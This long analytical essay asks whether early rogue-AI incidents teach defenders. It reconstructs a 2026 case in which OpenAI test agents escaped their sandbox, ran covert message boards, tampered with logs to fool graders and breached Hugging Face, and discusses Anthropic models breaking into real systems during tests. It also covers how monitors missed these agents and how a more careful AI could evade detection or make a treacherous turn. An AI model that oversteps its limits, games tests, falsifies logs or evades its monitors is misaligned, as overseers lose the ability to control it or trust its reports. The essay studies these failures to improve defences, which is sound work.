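# Would early rogue-AI incidents teach defenders to stop later ones?

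## The claim that early escapes would teach defenders

A rogue-AI incident is an event in which an AI system takes serious actions that its operators did not authorise. Several came to light in 2026. In the best known, models that OpenAI was testing in July broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. That combination has revived an old argument, among people who worry about much more capable systems, that failures like this may be how the world prepares for them.

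The strongest version of the argument holds that the first AI systems to escape control will be weak, or at least badly flawed. They will misjudge what they can do and leave traces, and defenders will catch them. Each incident will give defenders monitoring tools tested against a real opponent, staff who have handled a real emergency, and a public more willing to pay for both. The operators will shut down the failed system, which will retain nothing from the attempt. On this view, by the time a system arrives that could do irreversible harm, defenders will already have beaten a series of weaker ones.

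The claim is that early incidents would lead to defensive learning, a lasting change in tools, skills, rules or institutions that makes later incidents rarer or less harmful. Much policy depends on whether this is true. Letting weak systems fail in the open improves safety if defenders learn this way, but otherwise waiting for such failures takes up time that governments and companies could have used to prepare.

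### Terms

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him. An essay in Fortune (2026) recalled that most people weren't too worried, because they knew it couldn't actually do this. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It can do more or less anything on a computer that a person could.

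Developers therefore often test agents inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a slide deck, while software restricts what code the model can run and what that code can affect. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure. Nuclear plants, where she once audited safety, often physically disconnect their systems from the internet.

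Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. In an old example from OpenAI, an agent playing a boat-racing game keeps collecting the same targets and never finishes the course. OpenAI says reward hacking was also a primary driver of the July break-in, in which the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

That is why the definition of a rogue-AI incident leaves out motive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports a narrower definition from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the July agents only misbehaved. The broader definition is more useful for asking what defenders would learn, because they have to detect and stop the actions in either case. It is less clear whether they would learn the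 same things from an AI that cheats as from one that has escaped.

A warning shot is an incident, short of catastrophe, that could alert people to a larger danger of the same kind, though they may ignore it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late rescue. One event can be both. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on the skeptical side, counts it as a near miss when someone catches an AI copying out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. It does not count a case where the AI already operates independently of human control, with its own money and computing power.

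### The "Leeroy Jenkins" argument

Developers build weaker systems before stronger ones, so early incidents ought to involve weaker systems. The "Leeroy Jenkins" argument adds a selection effect that would hold even if every system arrived on the same day. The name comes from a video of the online game World of Warcraft, in which one player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. In the AI version, the team consists of hostile AIs, and the one that acts too early helps humanity.

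Suppose a thousand AI systems each secretly intend to seize power, and each must estimate how long to prepare before acting. They need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so most are roughly correct. But the system with the lowest estimate attacks first, and the lowest of a thousand such estimates averages about three and a half years. The first attack therefore comes from the most overconfident system, more than six years before it is ready, and alerts people to the others. With ten systems the lowest estimate averages about 6.9 years, and with three about 8.3. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the first attack tends to come earlier when there are more systems.

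An unready system might also have reasons to move early. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* considers a system with roughly 70 to 120 per cent of human ability. Its testers may discard it when they finish, so a poor chance now can look better than none later. Error can also lead a system to act early. In July, by OpenAI's account, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they wanted, and gained nothing by it, because they had misunderstood how the test would be marked.

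The arithmetic has several weaknesses. It assumes that the systems err independently, but a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, which brings the effective number of independent systems closer to one. Rapid progress also weakens it. If an early system plans on thirty years of preparation and a later one correctly plans on one year, the later system may strike first and be ready. Very cautious systems never join the early attackers. They might instead make what the AI-risk literature calls a treacherous turn, behaving well until they are strong enough to win. A failed system may also preserve something from its attempt. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters report that one OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on getting free of the company's constraints.

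Still, the argument requires only a few rash systems among many, which is a modest assumption. If we assume that early systems are weak and that defenders often catch them, the remaining question is what the defenders gain by doing so.

### Practice and warning

People who argue that early incidents would help defenders often fail to distinguish two benefits. Incidents give defenders practice, which improves their skills and tools. For example, engineers might fix a security hole, adjust an alarm, or learn whom to call in an overnight emergency. Incidents also warn people of the danger, which changes what they believe and therefore what they fund and what laws they pass.

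Incidents can give a company's engineers practice while giving the public hardly any warning. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the July incident felt like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but that inside it "related incidents have been happening for a while". Models had broken out of sandboxes before, and staff had tried to patch the holes each time. This practice evidently did not prevent the July incident, and the same employee thought it "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

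Publishing an incident doesn't guarantee that it will serve as a warning either. Anthropic disclosed in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped its sandbox. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that the account was deep in a 244-page system card (the document a developer issues about a model's abilities and tests) and that policymakers barely reacted.

Warning without practice is harder to find in real life, since people usually start working on a problem after a public alarm. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts the clearest example, a scenario exercise in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue in plain view, and the players shut it down internationally, even unplugging the servers, but they still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding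 on a few computers. The players had ample political will but seem to have lacked a rehearsed way of acting on it quickly. The result depends on the game's assumptions about how well an AI can hide, so it is weak evidence about the world, but it shows how defenders could get a warning without getting practice.

Lambert (2026) thinks, in *Lessons from the hacks*, that the 2026 break-ins gave ample warning about cyber risk. He still expects preparations to arrive late, because AI companies are under pressure to grow and the US government moves slowly.

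The best precedent for an incident that gave defenders both practice and warning is the Morris worm of November 1988, a self-copying program by a Cornell graduate student that disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the response as encouraging. System administrators who were mostly strangers to one another got practice by taking the program apart overnight. The worm also served as a warning, which led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The slow growth that followed is less encouraging. CERT was officially announced within five weeks, but its first team had four part-time workers, and the wider network of response teams took until about 2005 to assemble.

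Warnings can also build up over several events, while practice inside one company may not. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Fortune, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the July incident might not have prompted regulation on its own, but it came only months after other wake-up moments for US regulators.

### From an incident to a defence

For one escape to leave defenders in general better off, seven things have to go right.

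| Step | What has to happen | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees what the system is doing and tells a person who can stop it | The activity runs for weeks, or a team sees it and the people in charge never hear |
| Diagnose | Investigators find out why the system did it, as well as how it got out | Engineers close the hole and leave the cause in place |
| Share | Other organisations learn enough to protect themselves | Another company suffers the same kind of escape months later |
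| Act | Managers and governments change budgets, rules or plans | Hearings and statements, then business as before |
| Stay alert | People keep treating later incidents as serious | The tenth escape is a routine repair job |
| Build a fix that carries over | The defence still works against a more capable system | The fix stops last year's model and fails against the next |
| Finish in time | The work ends before a system arrives that could do irreversible harm | The right defence is ready a year late |

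If each of the seven steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, an incident would lead to a working defence about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). For a 50 per cent chance overall, each step would need to succeed about 91 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

It is fair to reply that more incidents would give defenders more chances to learn. If each incident has a one in five chance of getting through every step, five independent incidents give about a 67 per cent chance that at least one does. But the incidents are unlikely to be independent, since a company that missed the first escape because nobody was watching its test machines will probably miss the next one for the same reason. The hopeful case therefore depends more on whether someone fixes the weakest step between incidents than on how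 many incidents there are.

Practice and warning also depend on different steps. A company can improve its own tools without telling anyone, so failing to share does the company little harm, though it may greatly harm everyone else. Warning can work without a diagnosis, but lawmakers may then regulate the wrong thing. The deadline in the last row is partly a choice. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying after July that developers may have to pace AI development so that society has time to harden.

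### Who is hopeful, who is doubtful, and what would count

The Foundation for American Innovation essay is the plainest recent statement of the hopeful view. It argues that society should expect and even "welcome" incidents like July's, and be grateful for those that investigators can understand. *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) is also hopeful. Pueyo says his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone has probably fallen, because people are finally reacting.

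Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that early escapes would teach defenders. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers could trace the probable causes of the Apollo 1 fire, but AI companies cannot do the same for their models. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also calls it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes a middle position. He expects people to pay attention once a problem has started, which gives them "a few extra chances along the way", but not against a real superintelligence, which would take care to give no useful warning.

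The best evidence that early escapes teach defenders would be an identifiable change that followed an early incident and later stopped a stronger system, or caught it sooner. This evidence would be stronger if the later attempt happened at a different company. A shrinking gap between escape and detection, while models grew more capable, would also support the claim. Evidence against it would include the same kind of escape at a company that had read the first report, or detection times that stay flat while agents get faster. A count of incidents would settle very little, because many small escapes are consistent with both views, and a year with few reported incidents could mean either that the defences work or that the systems still trying have become harder to detect.

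## Noticing an incident and telling those who can stop it

Seeing an AI system misbehave does little good until the news reaches someone with the authority to stop it, a step called escalation. OpenAI's staff saw its agents misbehave in May, June and early July 2026. The tests continued or resumed within days each time, and the agents later breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is the fullest account of those weeks.

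### From the first notes to the June alert

Many of OpenAI's test agents had no direct access to the internet, but OpenAI gave them a shared login to an internal service called Artifactory, where they could fetch software components. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, turning the service into a message board.

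Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about this at first. The agents were writing notes with a login that OpenAI had given them, so an alarm set to detect break-ins would not have gone off.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. The team could have asked for the runs to stop, or told the security staff that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. The leaders who handled the next serious alarm, in July, did not know about the board, so the team's observation evidently never reached them. OpenAI's published accounts don't identify the team or explain why its observation went no further. One plausible reason is that no one in particular was responsible for following it up. OpenAI wrote afterwards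 that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". A researcher might have seen only an odd training result in what a security engineer would have called a breach.

Because of this silence, a problem that staff had already seen in one set of training runs was still present when OpenAI trained a more determined model. On 11 June the company began training the "highly persistent" model that would later lead the attack, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This model could use Artifactory and read the messages that earlier models had left.

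On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The responders knew much of what the agents were doing two weeks before the breach, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

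Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists that decision among the signals the company missed or failed to act on. It is hard to say why the staff made it. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's account includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so hostile-looking traffic could simply have meant that the test was working. The responders may also not have heard about the May sighting, in which case they would have thought this was the first incident.

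Pressure to keep testing may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. The newspaper had seen the messages, but the reproduced opening does not link the executives' reply to the decision of 27 June. Still, on-call staff at a company with those priorities would probably want strong evidence before halting a test.

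### The July repair

Late on 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. After an alert on 5 July, incident responders found scripts that let the agents run commands on the service and an administrator account that no employee had authorised. They took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, removed the shared login from new test runs, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

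As a response to a compromised server, this was competent. It was quick, it preserved evidence, and the vendor heard about the flaw within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

But the leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been running a message board, or understand what their communication meant. OpenAI's later post says the agents' messages were deleted as a side effect of the rebuild. Axios and Willison both describe OpenAI as deleting them, which might suggest that it knew what they were. OpenAI's account fits better with the decision to restart, since anyone who had understood the board would surely have asked whether the agents would make another. The leaders could have kept the tests off until somebody explained why the agents had taken over a server, or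 cut the agents off from Artifactory altogether, as OpenAI did on 20 July, after the breach.

The repair held for about 47 hours. Three attempts to reach outside sites failed on 6 July, so the new restrictions had some effect. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through a separate, previously unknown flaw. The 47 hours overstate how well the repair worked, because the hacking tests were off for most of that time. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside investigation of the incident, dates the first agents in its records of the restarted test to around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet about three hours later, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board.

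OpenAI notes that the agents behind the second board had been trained while the first one existed. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but not anything the models had learned from the earlier episode.

### How OpenAI discovered its own role

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but a large share of the agents on the board had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but could not find out what it was.

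OpenAI noticed none of this as it happened. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Ten days earlier OpenAI had restarted a hacking test whose agents had just taken over one of its servers, so its own agents were obvious suspects. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI connected them to the attack on 17 July.

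The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network, and that attack finally raised the alarm. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A more careful system might have used those credentials to blind the defenders.

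On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. That was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A week had passed since the breach, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

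The May sighting came 46 days before the breach began, the June alert 14 days before and the July alert six. The evidence grew stronger each time, but defenders had less time to act on it, and only hours once the attack was under way.

### What the outside investigators found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, studied the agents' side of the incident. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, so a security team that checked once a day could have missed all of this early growth.

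Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join, but none told a human. A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify. A company could add an inexpensive alarm by giving its test agents a channel for reporting trouble and telling them to use it. With 1,200 agents reading the board, a report from any one of the few that refused might have been enough, though agents willing to attack a stranger's servers may be poor informants.

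The investigation had narrow limits. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July onwards. The researchers had six days on site over three visits and could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of their judgement calls in drafting took account of a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents.

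The researchers relied on AI for most of the reading, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Their analysts were agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts made errors that took some time to catch, and the researchers could not rule out that the analysts had lied. The headcounts are probably sound, since the team found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The accounts of why agents did things deserve more caution.

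OpenAI's own safeguards and investigation were outside the scope of the report by Wijk and colleagues, which is its biggest gap on the question of escalation. They describe in detail how agents assigned work to one another, but they do not explain why the on-call staff let the June test continue. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

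### Deciding when to stop a test

The most useful record in this case would have been the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI was already monitoring it in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve how the monitors detect this kind of behaviour. Even if the estimate is right, the page would have come about six weeks after a human team saw the board.

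Logs also need to show who did what and when. When many agents share a login, it is harder to tell them apart. The transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In testing, these estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

The agents must not be able to edit the record, either. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had made the log misreport what it was doing. These were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic marker, not people. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. If so, investigators need to know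 which kind they have been given.

Deciding which signals should stop a test is harder, because nearly all of them can have an innocent cause. The events of May to July suggest some defaults for when to stop.

| Signal | Possible innocent cause | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| An agent without internet permission reaches an outside site | Someone configured the test wrongly | Stop the run first and investigate afterwards |
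| Agents that should be working separately exchange messages | One agent stumbled on another's files | Pause every run that uses the shared service |
| Attack traffic appears during a hacking test | The test asks for attacks | Check the target, and stop if it lies outside the test |
| An agent gains administrator rights on a shared system | Hardly any | Stop all runs with access and preserve the records |
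| A shared service fails | Heavy but legitimate use | Look for unauthorised use before restarting tests |

Under these rules the late-May sighting would have stopped the runs. So would the June alert, because the agents were probing OpenAI's own network.

Somebody also needs the power to apply them. It makes sense to let any on-call responder pause a test without asking permission, but to require approval for a restart from a senior person who has seen the whole history, including earlier sightings by other teams. This rule would have mattered most on 7 July, when OpenAI approved the restart without its response leaders knowing what others had seen in May and June. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this by telling responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

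Staff also can't fully carry out a decision to stop if they can't find everything that is running. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

The main argument against stopping early is that the alarm may be false. If a pause would prevent the whole loss from a real escape, it is worth making whenever the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the pause divided by that loss. For example, if a day's lost testing costs $100,000 and a breach costs $20 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.5%. These costs are invented, but the threshold will be low for any serious breach.

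The trouble with a low threshold is that staff must check many false alarms. If every alarm had exactly a half of one per cent chance of being real, 199 out of 200 would be false. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of agents monitored, and OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands in the July test. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 harmless runs would produce 300 false alarms, and checking each for half an hour would take 150 hours. Staff in that position learn to dismiss alerts, which is one way normalisation of deviance can begin.

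Two measures would help. Software can group alerts that involve the same shared service, so that a hundred agents on one message board produce one alarm. A company can also make pauses less disruptive by freezing one set of agents for an hour without ending the whole test. This lowers C and makes frequent stops practical. Raising the threshold would save staff time, but it would let more real escapes through.

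### Were the signals enough?

On a hopeful reading of this chronology, the failure was mainly organisational, which is easier to fix than a gap in the science because a company can write escalation rules in a week. The agents were easy to see, since they broke a server through overuse and wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of any wish to hide from people. Staff at OpenAI noticed the agents at least three times before the breach, with the tools they already had.

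The same facts also support a more doubtful reading. The events of May and June were minor rogue-AI incidents, the kind that are supposed to prepare defenders for worse ones. They happened at the same company as the next incident, on the same internal service, and within a few weeks. It is hard to imagine better conditions for learning, yet the breach still happened. The July repair is especially awkward for the hopeful view, because people took the problem seriously that time and still drew a lesson about the server instead of the one they needed about the agents using it.

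Hindsight makes both readings look clearer than they should, because the alert of 27 June is easy to pick out now. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its on-call staff handled that month, or how many were false alarms. Letting the test run was an understandable mistake if there were hundreds of alerts, but a bad one if there were three. OpenAI seems unsure how much blame to accept. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its post of the same day it wrote "should have".

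On balance, the doubtful reading explains more of what happened up to 20 July. In May and June, OpenAI was already failing to act on what its people saw, so a better detector would have helped little. The hopeful reading is a prediction about OpenAI's behaviour since then. The best evidence for it would be a later case in which someone saw a weak signal, stopped a run, and turned out to be right.

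### The incidents nobody detects

All of this evidence comes from an incident that defenders eventually caught. Defenders cannot learn from incidents they miss, and those are unlikely to be a random sample. Careless systems get caught more often, so known incidents will make AI systems look more careless than they are.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 100 incidents occur in a year, 80 involving careless systems and 20 involving careful ones, and that defenders detect 90 per cent of the careless cases and 10 per cent of the careful ones. They will find 72 careless cases and two careful ones, so careful systems will account for a fifth of all incidents but less than 3 per cent of the known ones. Now suppose that models improve until half of the 100 incidents involve careful systems. Defenders will find 45 careless cases and five careful ones. They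 could mistake the fall in known incidents from 74 to 50 for progress, but the total is unchanged and the number of undetected incidents has risen from 26 to 50.

The OpenAI case shows how much detection can depend on the agents' carelessness. The only serious response before the breach came after the agents overloaded an Artifactory server and caused an outage. Their attack on OpenAI's own network triggered the 19 July alert, but OpenAI says that attack played no part in the events leading to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had used Artifactory less and left OpenAI's network alone, neither the outage nor the alert would have happened when it did. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, since its evidence included the address of OpenAI's server, but OpenAI would then have depended on Hugging Face to tell it.

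Investigators can also miss activity when they search only for what they already know about. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues came from a search for signs of known steps in the intrusion, and covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant agent activity. An early scan for deception missed all the tampered logs. A later scan for tampering found the 96 cases but missed some that the researchers knew about from other sources.

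Other message boards have come to light since. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over an outside wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in their tests. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May. The July board became famous among these because it led to a breach.

Defenders can estimate what share of escapes they miss by staging fake ones without warning the monitoring team and counting how many it catches. This measures the detection rate only for escapes no more careful than those the testers can devise.

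Another way to estimate the total is to borrow a method ecologists use to count animals. If one monitor finds 40 incidents and a second, working independently, finds 30, with 20 on both lists, then the second caught half of what the first one found. If it catches half of all incidents, the true total is about 60, of which the two monitors together found 50. But the method fails in the case that matters most here, because a system careful enough to evade one monitor will probably evade the other too, which makes the estimate too low.

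## Working out why the system did it

OpenAI's repair of 5 July failed largely because engineers fixed a server but not whatever had led the agents to take it over. People build defences against what they think caused an incident, so if they are wrong, a defence can work as designed and still not prevent the next incident.

Suppose an agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test. The stranger's logs would look much the same whatever the agent's reason, but the right fix depends on the reason. The agent may have mistaken the computer for part of the exercise, in which case a clear list of permitted targets might have stopped it. Its task may have become impossible, in which case it needed a way to quit. Or it may have been prepared to continue regardless of its instructions, in which case the developer has to change the training or make sure the model can't reach outside systems.

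### Anthropic's two explanations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. It found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

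Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (quoted in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the year's incidents by Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026). The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an aligned model reliably acts as its developers intend, including by respecting limits. Anthropic took this view mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. If the models really believed the targets were practice targets, the remedy was to disconnect the tests properly.

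In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic's staff found test runs that the July search had missed, including one with a fourth break-in, from January. They widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

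| Model | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, where it downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's server stopped responding |
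| An unreleased research model | An unrelated outside system, where it downloaded files | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside system with administrator rights, and one person's private information | It used up its allowance of tokens |

On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and changed its explanation. It now named two alignment faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model continues a task even though this could do harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

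The change took 41 days. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed the models' internet access to the misconfiguration. That is still correct, but it explains how the models got out, not why they attacked what they found there.

### Checking what Mythos 5 said against what it did

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of the four and tested it most thoroughly. Its researchers first showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only three of them, about 1 per cent, as such evidence. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

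Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The instructions had ruled out internet access, so a sensible agent would at first doubt that anything it reached was real. But that doubt ought to weaken as evidence accumulates. If, to use invented figures, the model started out 99 per cent sure it was in a simulation, and each independent piece of evidence was twice as likely on the real internet, seven pieces would make the real internet the more likely explanation (2⁷ = 128, against starting odds of 99 to 1). Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, yet its stated view moved towards being in a simulation.

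The researchers cut the transcript at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgement 56 per cent of the time and stopped or cut back 7 per cent of the time.

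The wording of questions like these affects the answer. Resampling avoids this problem. The researchers edit one part of a transcript, run the model many times from that point with and without the edit, and count how often it takes the harmful step. Because only the edit differs between the two sets of runs, a difference in behaviour is evidence that the edited detail matters.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, extra signs of a real network raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without them. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because if a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. However, when a line in the tool output flatly stated that the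 host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Resampling has problems too. The reruns start partway through a transcript that already contains the model's earlier conduct, which may make it more likely to keep behaving the same way. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also had to invent responses from the outside world.

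Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. One tool translates that activity into a paragraph of plain language, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, 44 had an internal signal that the first tool translated as "this is real". The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, so this finding is less alarming than it would otherwise be. The tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but this may just be an accurate summary of text that argues for continuing. Anthropic reasonably treats these results as no more than weak support.

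The company says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The resampling seems to deserve more trust than the company gives it, because it does not depend on the model's honesty, which was in doubt. All of these methods relied heavily on AI graders to sort the outputs, and the company designed the methods itself to examine its own product, so METR's investigation will be an important check.

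Defenders can also build the July mistake into a defence. Anthropic tried one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that the activity was allowed. When the model's reasoning was removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Reading the chain of thought might have helped at OpenAI, but a defence that relied on it here would have repeated the investigators' error.

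### Similar break-ins with different causes

The other incidents happened in tests from the same outside firm, with the same kind of open connection, and yet their causes look different.

When asked, Opus 4.7 said 89 per cent of the time that the company was a genuine business, but it also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to be there. It seems to have inferred that any system it could reach from the exercise, if it had the right name, was part of the exercise. In reruns it acted against the site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record for an established business barely changed this (67 per cent). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero. The original instructions had not said which systems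 were off limits. More evidence that the company was real would have made little difference, but a sentence about permission might well have prevented the incident.

The research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was in a sealed replica, and attacked a neighbouring system. The researchers then reran the episode with one change, telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone.

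Resampling suggests it was lucky that the model stopped when it recognised a real company. In reruns from the same moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would need 13 stretches, or about 130 actions, to have a better than even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

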